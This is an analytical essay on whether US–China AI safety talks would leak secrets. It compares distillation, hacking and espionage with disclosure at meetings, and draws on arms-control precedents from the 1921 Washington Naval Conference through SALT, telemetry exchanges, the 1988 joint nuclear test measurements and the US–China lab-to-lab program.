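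On 8 September, the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness (Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026)). A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three-quarters of an English word. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called this copying the "core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' development strategy. China called the accusation "groundless" (Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026)).

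Conversation moves information far more slowly than collecting a model's output does. A delegate who talked without pause for six hours a day at a two-day meeting would produce about 108,000 words, or 144,000 tokens. Matching a billion tokens of model output would take nearly 7,000 such meetings. Volume is a poor measure of value, since one sentence about an unreleased model could be worth more than a million answers from a released one. But a company that wants its model to behave like an American one needs a large volume of output, so it has no reason to send anyone to a summit for that purpose.

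American companies have found the copying hard to stop. Anthropic barred users in China and then, in September 2025, extended the ban to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by Chinese entities. But according to ASIS International, a House Foreign Affairs Committee report in April 2026 found that Chinese users had kept access to American models through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries.

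Hacking is the third route. In August 2026 the NSA (2026), the FBI and a military cyber unit jointly warned about QTFY, a China-linked group that targets military systems and critical infrastructure. The fourth route is reading the system cards and safety frameworks that American companies publish, which requires no spying.

Americans have plenty of sources on China too. They can download and test most Chinese models and read what Chinese researchers write. In September the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu published a blog post that became popular in China, and *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates part of it. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. He expected AI to match his work within six months to a year, and said he kept going because other companies would develop the technology anyway. The post gives American officials a very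 frank account of the pressures inside a leading Chinese laboratory. But Liu broke off one thought because he feared censors would block it, so public writing shows only part of what such people think.

### Do talks add anything?

The extra risk from talks is the chance that a secret would otherwise stay safe, multiplied by the chance that the talks reveal it. If a secret has a 95% chance of reaching China anyway and a 10% chance of coming out in the talks, the talks raise the chance that China learns it by only half a percentage point (5% of 10%). The same 10% chance adds far more risk when the secret is otherwise well protected.

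| Secret | Chance it gets out anyway | Chance the talks reveal it | Risk added by the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a released model can do | 95% | 10% | 0.5 points |
| The design of a company's data center | 40% | 1% | 0.6 points |
| Which test result would make the government block a model's release | 10% | 10% | 9 points |

The figures are invented, but they show that the argument that talks add little is weakest for intentions and worries, which are generally harder to steal than code and come up naturally in diplomacy. No delegate could convey the thousands of pages of the data-center design in conversation, but a delegate could reveal in one sentence the result that would make the government block a release. That information may exist only in the minds of a few officials.

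Spies can still steal them. In 2023 hackers linked to China broke into Microsoft's email service and read the messages of Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary who oversaw export controls, and Nicholas Burns, the ambassador in Beijing. The US Cyber Safety Review Board later reported that the hackers had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The hackers could learn from these messages what American officials were saying to one another, which is usually more revealing than what they say to a Chinese delegation.

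Journalists also find out about governments' worries. In August 2026, *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that Beijing privately feared the American model even while promoting open AI to the world. Governments also announce some of their demands. By the end of that month, the press was reporting China's terms for the coming dialogue, according to the headline of Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026). So the 10% in the last row of the table may be too low for some intentions, in which case the talks would add less.

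But the table also assumes that talks and theft reveal information separately, when each may help a rival interpret the other. Suppose Chinese intelligence has stolen two drafts of an American testing policy, only one of which delays any model that can break into a bank. The analysts cannot tell which draft the government adopted until an American delegate mentions that "the bank test" held up a release in the spring. The remark would have meant little to someone without the drafts. On this view, the more a rival has stolen, the more it can learn from a conversation, so successful Chinese espionage is a reason for more care in the talks.

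Talks can help an intelligence officer test a source. An officer who doubts an informant's report about an American company can raise the subject at a meeting and see whether the American experts look surprised.

It is hard to say which effect is larger. Talks would probably add little technical know-how, because spies get much more of it through the other routes, in a form engineers can use. Talks could add a good deal about intentions, unresolved disputes and who the important people are. Blumenthal's warning about intellectual property therefore seems to concern one of the less likely losses, unless the two sides begin comparing their newest testing methods in detail.

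Tarun Chhabra, who helped lead the American delegation in Geneva and now works for Anthropic, told senators in December 2025 that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap in AI (Chhabra (2025)). Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit if they had fewer chips. Still, Chhabra is one of the few Americans to have taken part in official AI talks with China, and the single point he wanted the senators to remember was about chips rather than what talks might reveal.

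His move to a company also shows that a delegate can learn more secrets after the talks. An intelligence service that keeps notes on the people it meets may find some of those people working at an AI laboratory a few years later.

### Talks as a source of intelligence on China

Several former officials think the United States would be the one to benefit from talks. Jeannette Chu, the former export-control attaché who sees dialogue as a way to find Chinese weaknesses, said in July 2026 that it served American "self-preservation from a national security standpoint". According to Chow, other former officials responsible for China policy agreed that talks would serve American security even if they led to nothing further.

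Her argument and the objection both assume that people reveal things when they meet. If Americans can find Chinese weaknesses this way, Chinese officials can find American ones. The important question is which side learns more that it could not have learned elsewhere.

The United States would probably learn more than China about the other side's politics and institutions. A Chinese analyst can follow disputes over American AI policy through congressional hearings, court rulings, leaked memos and company blogs. An American analyst has much less information for working out whether China's security ministry or its industry ministry would decide how to handle a dangerous model. She could learn more from a few hours with the officials concerned than from months of reading. China's travel restrictions make these hours more valuable because they leave fewer chances to meet Chinese experts elsewhere.

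China may learn more than the United States about unreleased technology. The most capable American models are closed, so China has more to gain from a careless remark about one of them. Beijing can also choose delegates who know little, as it seems to have done when it picked the leaders of its Geneva team. Chu's case would be weak if American engineers spent two days with Chinese diplomats who had never seen a test result.

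Chu left the Beijing embassy in 2010, and she made a general argument, without an example of Washington learning something about Chinese AI in a meeting. People with more recent experience of AI dialogues also defend them. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman, who spent seven years in a track II dialogue on AI and national security, discussed the importance of keeping such contacts going. He and his host also discussed the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks. But people rarely spend seven years in a dialogue they consider useless or dangerous, so his support is to be expected.

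### Has anything leaked since 2024?

There is no public evidence that either side has obtained a secret through the AI talks since they began in Geneva in May 2024. Prosecutors have not charged anyone with passing secrets through them, and neither government has publicly accused the other of using them for espionage. The American accusations of 2026 concern distillation, hacking and theft by employees. The closest public episode is a leak from separate talks on cyberattacks in December 2024. The Wall Street Journal obtained an account of what a Chinese official said there about Volt Typhoon, which the Americans in the room already knew.

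This clean record is weak evidence that talks are safe, because there have been so few of them. Suppose each official meeting had a 20% chance of producing a serious leak and half of such leaks eventually became public, so that each meeting had a 10% chance of producing a public leak. After three meetings, in Geneva, New York and Shenzhen, there would still be a 73% chance (0.9³) of having heard of no leaks. The record may be even weaker evidence than this suggests, because the known discussions contained little technical detail and an intelligence service that had recruited a delegate would try to hide it.

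The unofficial dialogues have a longer record. If one had met 14 times with the same odds of a public leak each time, the chance of no public leak would be only 23%, so the absence of one would be more reassuring. But a leak from an unofficial dialogue is probably less likely to be noticed. An official who thinks he has said too much may have to report it, whereas a professor may never realize that he has, and no agency would be looking for the loss.

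The risk will also depend on who is in the delegations. Lim and Kok noted in September that the plan for an alert system left out the private sector. If company experts join the talks, a clean record from meetings between diplomats and trade officials will be weak evidence of how large the new risk is.

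## What did earlier arms-control talks reveal?

There have been too few AI talks to show what such meetings usually give away. Arms-control talks have a much longer record, and historians can now read the secret files from some of them. In the best-documented cases, rivals learned about each other's bargaining limits, the size of each other's forces, the flight performance of each other's missiles and the power of each other's nuclear tests. Spies and careless officials supplied part of this, but the governments handed over much of the technical information themselves.

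### Washington, 1921: Tokyo's fallback positions

Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened the Washington Naval Conference on 12 November 1921 by proposing that the naval powers scrap many of their capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers). His plan would have left the American, British and Japanese fleets in the ratio 10:10:6. The Japanese delegation asked for 10:7.

Japanese planners assumed that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50% larger than the defending one, according to Sadao Asada's chapter in Goldstein and Maurer's *The Washington Conference, 1921-22* (1994). At a ratio of 10:7, the American fleet would be 43% larger than Japan's, which was not quite enough, but at 10:6 it would be 67% larger. The Japanese knew, partly from a confidential American war plan they had obtained in October 1920, that American planners had reached much the same estimate.

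The Americans had better intelligence on the conference itself. Herbert Yardley, a former State Department clerk, ran a secret codebreaking office in New York that read the Japanese delegation's cables. The U.S. Army says his team deciphered or translated nearly 5,000 messages over a few months. The most famous left Tokyo on 28 November, and Yardley's office decoded it on 2 December, according to NSA's *The Many Lives of Herbert O. Yardley*. It told the delegates to avoid a clash with the United States and Britain. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, sets out the positions it gave them:

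1. A ratio of 10:7.
2. A ratio of 10:6.5.
3. A ratio of 10:6, if Japan could keep its new battleship *Mutsu* in place of an older ship and the powers agreed to reduce or freeze their Pacific fortifications.
4. Hughes's original 10:6, which the delegates were to avoid if possible.

Yardley later compared the negotiation to a poker game in which one player has seen the other's hidden card. The treaty allowed the United States 525,000 tons of capital ships and Japan 315,000. A 10:7 ratio would have given Japan 367,500 tons, so the decrypts could have lowered Japan's allowance by at most 52,500 tons, or one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty permitted.

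They probably won less than that, because Hughes had other reasons to hold firm. Admiral Kato Tomosaburo, the head of the Japanese delegation, had publicly weakened his own position. On 17 November he called a press conference to insist that Japan needed 10:7, then called another a few hours later and asked for "slightly greater than sixty per cent". By 23 November the American ambassador in Tokyo had reported that Japan's government badly wanted an agreement and that Kato needed no great concessions. Asada adds that Kato had decided to accept 10:6 as soon as he heard Hughes propose it, because Japan couldn't afford a naval race.

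Kato deliberately disclosed what led to the trade that settled the matter. On 1 December, the day before Yardley's office decoded the telegram, Kato told the British delegate Arthur Balfour how much American fortifications in the Philippines and Guam worried Japan. According to a later State Department record, he suggested that the powers stop fortifying the Pacific. Kato agreed that Balfour should pass this on to Hughes.

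Tokyo dropped its demand for 10:7 about ten days later, and the powers announced the ratio on 15 December. Japan kept the *Mutsu*, and in return the United States kept two more modern battleships and Britain could build two new ones (The Spectator, 1921). The powers also froze fortifications on many of their Pacific islands. These terms were very close to Tokyo's third position, and Hughes accepted them even though he had read that Japan might settle for its fourth. He gave up little by agreeing to the freeze, because he expected Congress to refuse money for the fortifications, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*.

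Markle concludes that the decrypts confirmed Hughes's plan and did not change it. NSA's *The Black Chamber* (2021) calls them "of mixed importance" but says they helped the Americans bring Japan down to the minimum terms it would accept. These judgments are compatible, since a negotiator who knows the other side will give way is less likely to abandon his plan.

The cables were more unusual for showing disagreement within the Japanese government. In January, as the powers worked out which islands the freeze would cover, Japan's delegates urged Tokyo in at least ten cables to accept the situation. In one, Kato in effect defended the Anglo-American position against his own government's, which Hughes could not have learned by watching him across the negotiating table.

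Intercepted messages can also mislead. Markle infers from them that the delegation came up with the 10:7 demand in Washington, and that Kato was therefore bluffing when he told Hughes it came from Tokyo. But Asada shows that the Japanese navy had considered 70% its minimum since 1907, and that a naval committee had repeated the demand in July 1921. An American who read only the cables could have made the same mistake as Markle.

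The secret lasted until 1931, when Yardley, who had lost his job, published a book about it. Some Japanese newspapers condemned the Americans, and others blamed their own foreign ministry for using weak codes. The book probably deepened a resentment that already existed before Japan announced in 1934 that it would leave the naval treaty. New Zealand Herald's *European Navies* (1921) shows Japanese papers denouncing the ratio as a surrender the same month the powers agreed to it, when nobody outside the American government knew about the codebreaking.

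### SALT: a press leak and a borrowed set of numbers

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union opened in Helsinki in November 1969. The Americans accepted a Soviet proposal to ban all news announcements and background briefings, according to Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT*.

The ban did not stop leaks in Washington. On 23 July 1971 The New York Times published an article by William Beecher that described the American proposals. CIA's *Press Allegations re Use of Agency Polygraph* (1973) calls the article "devastatingly accurate" and says it quoted directly from a memorandum the White House had sent to Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator.

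Nixon Presidential Library's *Tape Subject Log* (2024), which lists the subjects of a White House conversation about Beecher's article, refers to a proposal that leaked before the Americans presented it to the Soviet Union. People usually describe this as a leak of the American fallback position, but if the log is right, Moscow mainly learned early of an offer it was about to receive. That is less valuable than knowing what the Americans would accept if the offer failed. Phyllis Schlafly's *SALT Secrecy and Advisers*, a polemic by a conservative opponent of the talks, makes the fair point that Beecher gave away no weapon designs.

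President Richard Nixon was furious that the leak might weaken his negotiating position. The day after the article appeared, he told two aides that he wanted hundreds of State and Defense department officials to agree to lie-detector tests, according to the Nixon Presidential Library's *July 24, 1971 Conversation Between Nixon, Krogh and Ehrlichman*. He admitted he did not know how accurate the tests were but said "they'll scare the hell out of people". One of the aides, Egil Krogh, helped run a White House unit set up to stop leaks. Six weeks later, that unit burgled a psychiatrist's office in a different case. The arms talks continued, and Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the first SALT agreements in May 1972. It is hard to point to a term in them that resulted from the article.

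The White House had already deliberately given the Soviet Union a bargaining advantage. On 9 January 1971, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would accept an agreement on missile defenses if the Soviet Union kept working on limits for offensive weapons. He and Nixon did not tell senior American officials about these conversations, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. Moscow did tell its chief negotiator, Vladimir Semenov. He then tried to get a better deal from Smith's delegation, which didn't know what the White House had offered. Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith* describes the embarrassment this caused.

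The Soviet government also withheld information about its weapons from its own delegates. Soviet negotiators would not supply figures for their forces, so the talks relied on American estimates and even on American names for Soviet missiles. At one session Semenov, who had been a deputy foreign minister for a decade, became confused about whether the American Minuteman or the Soviet SS-9 was the larger missile. The SS-9 was much larger, and General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer present, interrupted to correct him. According to *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974), Ogarkov then urged a senior American delegate to stop discussing Soviet hardware in such detail, because such matters "need not concern our civilian colleagues".

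The Americans learned from Ogarkov's request that the Soviet military kept basic facts from its own diplomats, and that a Soviet diplomat's assurances about weapons might be unreliable. They learned nothing about the SS-9, which American satellites had photographed for years. Information also went the other way, since the Americans were teaching a Soviet deputy minister about Soviet missiles.

Even when the Americans were open, they could be hard to read. In a discussion published by the National Security Archive, a Soviet participant recalled that the Americans knew more about strategic doctrine but kept getting drawn into details. He often couldn't tell whether they were negotiating or trying to impress him, and found it hard to report to Moscow what they were talking about.

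The 1972 agreement on offensive weapons froze the number of land-based missile launchers without saying what the number was. The SALT II treaty of June 1979 came with an agreed data base, in which each government stated its own totals:

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles | 1,054 | 1,398 |
| Launchers for submarine missiles | 656 | 950 |
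| Heavy bombers | 573 | 156 |
| Total | 2,283 | 2,504 |

When the Soviet delegation first handed over its figures, Semenov reportedly told his American counterpart that this had repealed 400 years of Russian history. Washington already knew the numbers from its own satellites, but they were useful because the two sides had to agree on what to count. A government that has signed a count of 1,398 launchers also finds it harder to explain any additional ones.

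The Americans could safely accept the Soviet count because they had their own. If Moscow had declared 1,200 launchers, they would have known the figure was wrong. The Soviet Union also risked little by disclosing the true figure, because it was confirming what the Americans could already see.

### Telemetry: handing over the data from missile tests

During a test flight, a missile radios measurements such as acceleration, temperature and fuel flow to engineers on the ground. These data are called telemetry, and a rival with the right antennas can record them too.

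Acceleration alone can reveal a good deal. Suppose the last stage of a missile weighs 2,000 kilograms and its engine pushes with a steady force of 20,000 newtons. It accelerates at 10 meters per second squared. If it then releases a 200-kilogram warhead, the same force pushes only 1,800 kilograms, and the acceleration jumps to 11.1. A listener who sees three such jumps can infer that the missile was built to release at least three warheads, and a good estimate of the engine's force would also give their weight. (Real data are messier, because the missile gets lighter as it burns fuel.)

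The Soviet Union began to encrypt some of its telemetry in the 1970s. Christopher Boyce, an employee of the American company TRW, sold Moscow secrets about American satellites that could pick up such signals, until the FBI arrested him in January 1977. It is hard to say how much of the later encryption resulted from his betrayal, since some had started earlier. The United States lost its listening posts in Iran in the 1979 revolution and partly replaced them with posts in western China that it ran with Beijing.

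SALT II limited how much a new missile could differ from an old one, and the Americans needed telemetry to check this. The treaty allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but it did not specify who would decide whether it did. In the 1980s Washington complained that the Soviet Union was encrypting nearly everything from its tests of the SS-25 missile. Moscow asked which measurements the Americans needed. Washington refused to answer because an honest answer would have shown which signals the United States could intercept and which it was missing.

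START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1991, avoided this difficulty by requiring each side to share all its missile-test telemetry. Each had to broadcast it without encryption and give the other recordings of it, along with the information needed to interpret them. Because the Americans demanded all the measurements, the Soviets could not tell from the demand which ones the Americans lacked.

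| Treaty | Encrypting telemetry | Telemetry handed over |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (signed 1979, never in force) | Allowed unless it impeded verification | None |
| START I (in force 1994–2009) | Banned, with limited exceptions | From nearly all test flights |
| New START (in force 2011–2026) | No general ban | From up to five launches a year on each side |

New START required less telemetry partly because it limited different things. START I had capped the total weight that Soviet missiles could carry and assigned each missile type a number of warheads, and telemetry helped to check both. New START dropped the cap on weight and let inspectors count the warheads on individual missiles.

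Russia had also come to think the exchange unfair. It was developing new missiles while the United States mostly flew old ones, so equal rules gave the Americans more new information. In December 2009 Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, suggested that if Washington wanted data on Russian missiles, it should provide data on its missile defenses. Washington did not agree. As a compromise, the two countries exchanged data from equal numbers of launches, and each chose which of its own launches to include. A government could therefore withhold data from the flights it cared about most. The data still built some confidence, but they were a poor guide to the newest missiles.

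### 1988: measuring each other's nuclear tests

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country ratified the treaty for 16 years, partly because they disagreed about how to measure the power of a test. The Reagan administration said some Soviet tests had probably broken the limit.

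The United States relied on seismic waves to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests, and many seismologists thought it had misread them. The hard, old rock under the Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, transmits these waves better than the rock under the American site in Nevada, so an explosion in Kazakhstan looked bigger than one of the same size in Nevada. Seismic magnitude rises by about 0.8 when an explosion becomes ten times as powerful, and the geology at Semipalatinsk added about 0.35. An analyst who applied the Nevada scale to a Soviet test would overestimate its power by a factor of 10^(0.35/0.8), or about 2.7, so a legal test of 100 kilotons would look like an illegal one of 270 kilotons.

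In the Joint Verification Experiment, the United States and the Soviet Union each let the other measure one of its nuclear tests at the test site. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The American method used a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave spread through the rock and crushed the cable from the end nearest the explosion, while instruments on the surface timed how fast the cable shortened. A more powerful bomb produces a faster shock wave, so the scientists could calculate the yield without knowing what was inside the bomb.

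The hosts disclosed quite a lot to make this work. They let a rival's weapon scientists spend weeks at one of their most secret sites, described the rock around the hole and said how far the cable was from the bomb. They kept the weapon's design secret by sealing the bomb in a canister. The cable was a remaining risk, because equipment so near a nuclear explosion can also pick up electrical signals from its first instants, and an expert might deduce something about the design from those. The verification rules that the governments later agreed on allowed the host to fit a device to block such signals. (Instruments for inspecting warheads have since taken the same idea much further.)

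There is no public evidence that either side lost a design secret through the experiment or used it to recruit a spy. The main gain was a Soviet explosion of known size, which the Americans could use to correct their seismic estimates of other tests. This helped Washington judge compliance better from a distance and gave Moscow better evidence against an accusation it considered false.

The two governments signed the new verification rules in June 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. The Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test in October, so the Americans never used the new rules to measure a Soviet explosion. The meetings between the scientists had a more lasting effect than the rules, because they helped make cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories possible.

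### How well do these cases fit AI?

The lessons about bargaining apply best to AI talks, since they don't depend on the weapon. If Washington and Beijing negotiate over how soon each must report an AI accident, either could weaken its bargaining position the way Japan did, through an intercepted cable or a delegate's second press conference. The 1921 case also suggests that the damage may be limited, since Japan's negotiators got the concession they valued most after they told the other side what it was.

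Kissinger's private offer shows the risk of negotiating through several channels. The US and China are discussing AI through their presidents, the Treasury and the new dialogue, so a Chinese delegation could compare what American officials say in each and pursue the best offer. American delegates can guard against this only if their government tells them what it has already said in the other channels.

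The data exchanges are a weaker precedent because AI models mostly can't be counted the way missiles can. A missile silo takes a long time to build and stays in place, so a satellite could check the Soviet figure of 1,398. If China declared 12 dangerous models, the United States would have no similar way to check, and the number would mean little because an operator can copy a model onto thousands of machines in a day. Large data centers, which use a great deal of electricity, are easier to count, but counting them would not show what the models inside were for.

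Missile tests were also hard to hide. Launches show up on radar, so each side knew roughly how many recordings the other had to hand over under START I. A company can test an AI model without anyone outside noticing, so a treaty that required both sides to share all their AI test results would be much easier to evade.

The 1988 experiment is the closest match for an exchange on testing, with two important differences. A cable that measures an explosion does not help anyone build a bomb, whereas elicitation techniques can make a rival's AI models more dangerous. Moscow and Washington could also both measure explosions in kilotons, but there is no such shared unit for a model's ability to hack. The experiment therefore supports starting with a model that anyone can download. If American testers consistently rated it as more dangerous than Chinese testers did, each government would know to adjust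 the other's warnings, much as the seismologists adjusted for the rock in Kazakhstan.

Another difference is that the Soviet and American governments owned their missiles and bombs, so they could hand over a recording or open a test site once they had decided to. AI companies own the equivalent records and may refuse to share them even with their own country's diplomats, much as Ogarkov's generals did in SALT. A Chinese tester who has spent months with a released American model could easily know its weaknesses better than the Treasury official across the table, who might have to call the company to check what the tester said.

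The timetable may be the hardest part to copy. SALT took almost ten years to produce an agreed table of numbers, and the two sides needed another 12 years to agree to share nearly all their telemetry. The weapons changed slowly enough for such long negotiations to be worthwhile. The Minuteman family of missiles is still in service, while a frontier AI model may be out of date within a few months.

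## What happened when American laboratories shared nuclear safety methods with rivals?

A government shares a nuclear safety method so that its rival will use it, unlike a missile count, which gives the rival information about the government's own weapons. American officials and nuclear laboratories had to decide how much to share about safety with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan. Their decisions are the closest precedents for sharing AI safety techniques.

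### The locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from exploding until someone enters a code, which the weapon's guards do not hold. If the code has six digits and the weapon disables itself after ten wrong guesses, a thief has one chance in 100,000 of guessing it. The physicist Harold Agnew pressed for such locks after touring NATO bases in 1960 and seeing American bombs on allied aircraft with a lone American sentry beside them. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons in Europe.

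Washington told Moscow about the idea within months. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's top lawyer, described the locks in a speech at an arms-control conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Some accounts add that American scientists explained them privately to Soviet colleagues. The United States would be safer if no Soviet officer could fire a weapon on his own. The news was useful to Moscow and also reassuring, because Moscow feared that West Germany might gain control of American bombs.

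Explaining the idea of a PAL, a coded lock on a nuclear weapon, reveals almost nothing about American bombs. But an engineer who knows where the lock sits in a warhead, which circuits it interrupts and how it resists tampering has learned something about the warhead, and perhaps how to get around the lock. The United States kept those details secret. The Soviet Union did put coded locks on many of its weapons, but it is hard to say how much the American hints contributed. In a 1971 agreement, each government promised to maintain and improve its own safeguards against unauthorized use, without having to show them to the other.

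China later asked for more than the idea of permissive action links (PALs). Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, visited China's nuclear test site at Lop Nur in 1982 as a private citizen. Hecker (2026) recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that Agnew brought home a Chinese request for help with PALs. The Department of Energy, which owns Los Alamos, refused because it said the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty forbade such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

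The legal argument looks weak, because the treaty's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear powers, and China had tested a bomb early enough to count as an existing nuclear power. American secrecy law was probably a firmer obstacle. By 1994 Los Alamos suspected that China had obtained help from Russia with PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon. If so, the refusal protected American designs but gave Washington no influence over how well the Chinese locks worked.

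The treaty was a more serious obstacle to helping Pakistan, which it doesn't recognize as a nuclear power. After the attacks of September 2001, Washington offered to help Pakistan secure its arsenal and spent roughly $100 million on aid including helicopters, night-vision goggles, detection equipment and training, but it did not hand over PALs. Pakistani officers were wary of American locks anyway, since they might contain a hidden way to switch the weapons off. A Chinese company might have the same worry about American software for controlling its AI models.

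### Know-how that people can't write down

In *Keep your enemies safer* (Ding, 2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares these decisions to explain why countries with more experience of nuclear safety have shared it with some rivals but not others, even though an accident anywhere would endanger everyone. The usual explanation is politics, and Ding adds that the technology matters too. A simple method can be explained in a speech, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up by working together and can't fully put into words.

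To pass on tacit knowledge, specialists must spend time together and answer unplanned questions, and they may reveal secrets. Ding argues that unless they have already cooperated enough on technical work to build trust and learn each side's limits, their governments will withhold complex methods, even if both would gain from sharing them.

Ding's strongest contrast is between Russia and China in the 1990s. American and Russian weapons scientists, some of whom had met through the joint test measurements of 1988, worked together for years to secure Russian nuclear material. American contacts with Chinese scientists were newer, and the Americans did not share their most complex safety methods. Ding traces how this happened through interviews and archives, which are better evidence than the outcomes alone. But Russia was also poor, fairly friendly and in danger of losing track of its plutonium,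 whereas many in Washington saw China as a rising rival. With so few cases, we can't tell how much of the difference was due to trust between scientists.

If Ding is right, an AI exchange would face the same difficulty. A government can publicly announce that an AI agent should need a second person's approval before it changes its own permissions. But teaching another country's engineers to find ways an agent might get around that rule would take weeks of working side by side, and those engineers would see much else in the process.

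### From a friendship in Copenhagen to a government program

The US–China exchange grew out of personal contacts. In 1964 Yang Fujia, a physicist from Fudan University in Shanghai, worked in Copenhagen alongside Ray Nix, who later joined Los Alamos. Yang came to Los Alamos with a Chinese delegation in 1978 and spent the next 16 years introducing the laboratory's scientists to the people who built China's bombs. Few Americans understood how close he was to the weapons program. In June 1988 he brought five of the program's scientists to Los Alamos, including Yu Min, whom many call the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

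Hecker, who directed Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, went to China twice in 1994. He had seen Russia struggle to guard its nuclear material after the Soviet collapse and wanted to know whether China had the same problem. At the civilian institute he visited that March, he found security "lax or non-existent". He and his colleagues also concluded that China relied on careful handling to keep its warheads safe, instead of designing them so that an accident could not set off a nuclear explosion.

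Chinese scientists wanted to work on warhead safety, and Hecker listed it among the areas for cooperation, but the State Department kept the program much narrower. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, traces the program's formal start to a July 1994 letter in which Robert Einhorn, a State Department official, asked the Department of Energy to set up contacts on arms control and nonproliferation. China's weapons laboratory, the China Academy of Engineering Physics, accepted in 1995. The three American weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, took part.

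### What the scientists did, and who approved it

The main project was a joint demonstration of how to guard nuclear material, held near Beijing in June 1998. It did not require anyone to discuss the design of a bomb. The two sides equipped a vault so that an intruder would set off an alarm and an employee who removed a little plutonium at a time would cause a mismatch between the measurements and the accounts. The Chinese provided the room, the nuclear material and the instruments for measuring it. The Americans provided sensors, a display for entries and alarms, and accounting software.

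Other projects dealt with export controls and verification of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which both countries had signed in 1996. In August 1997, 18 scientists traveled 28 hours from China's weapons laboratory in the southwest to a workshop in Beijing, where Americans explained how their laboratories help the government decide which nuclear technologies to control. The US embassy called the workshop the "only inroad" into the military side of China's nuclear work, according to Prindle.

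The Chinese turned down one American proposal that sounded harmless. In 1996 the Americans suggested jointly studying the seismic waves from mining explosions in both countries, so that analysts would not mistake a mine blast for a nuclear test. The institute that had run China's tests declined because the data might help outsiders work out how powerful those tests had been. It had good reason to worry, since the 1988 measurements in Kazakhstan had let the Americans correct their estimates of Soviet tests in much the same way.

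American officials controlled the program closely. The State Department chaired a group that also included the departments of Energy and Defense, the National Security Council, the White House science office and the arms-control agency. According to *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), this group approved every topic, the embassy in Beijing approved every activity, and counterintelligence officers took part at the laboratories. Only two people at each American laboratory ran the program, and each country paid its own costs.

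Hecker found the bureaucracy "stifling". The supervision probably made careless disclosure less likely, but it also kept the American scientists from following up on the research they had discussed with Chinese weapons designers, and they lost touch with many of the designers. The Americans had hoped to move on to warhead safety after proving themselves on permitted subjects, but they never did.

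### The Cox report

In June 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under Christopher Cox, a California Republican, to find out whether American satellite companies had given China missile technology. That October the committee extended its inquiry to the nuclear laboratories. Its five Republicans and four Democrats approved their report unanimously in December, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's Technology Acquisitions*, and published a declassified version on 25 May 1999.

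The committee said China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W-88, a compact weapon carried on Trident submarines. It said this had put China's design information "on a par with our own" and saved it years of work. Part of its argument was that China's 45 nuclear tests, compared with about 1,030 by the United States, were too few for China to have developed modern warheads alone.

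The committee also accused Chinese scientists of using the exchange visits to collect intelligence and pick out Americans to target. It said they showed off what they already knew about American designs in meetings to draw out more, a technique intelligence officers call elicitation. It also said they had misled the Americans about their own aims. The committee complained that the government had never properly weighed the risks of such contacts against the benefits.

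Its best evidence of theft was a document containing design information on the W-88 warhead, which a Chinese man had brought to the CIA in 1995. The CIA later decided that Chinese intelligence had sent him. Nobody has explained convincingly why Beijing would reveal a successful theft.

On 6 March 1999 The New York Times reported a breach at Los Alamos. Two days later the government announced that it had dismissed a suspect, Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born American who worked on the computer codes for simulating nuclear weapons. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts of mishandling secrets, but not with giving any to China. He spent nine months in solitary confinement. In September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him for his treatment. The Times then published a long note admitting faults in its coverage. Hecker calls Lee's security violations "egregious", but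 the government never proved that Lee spied, and his case had nothing to do with the alarms and accounting software in the exchange.

### How the exchange ended

China formally ended the exchange. In February 1999, a month after the White House had released some of the committee's conclusions, Chinese agencies told the Americans that the next project would have to wait for "a more propitious time". They canceled the remaining projects over the following months. Agencies and members of Congress in Washington were also strongly discouraging contact with China.

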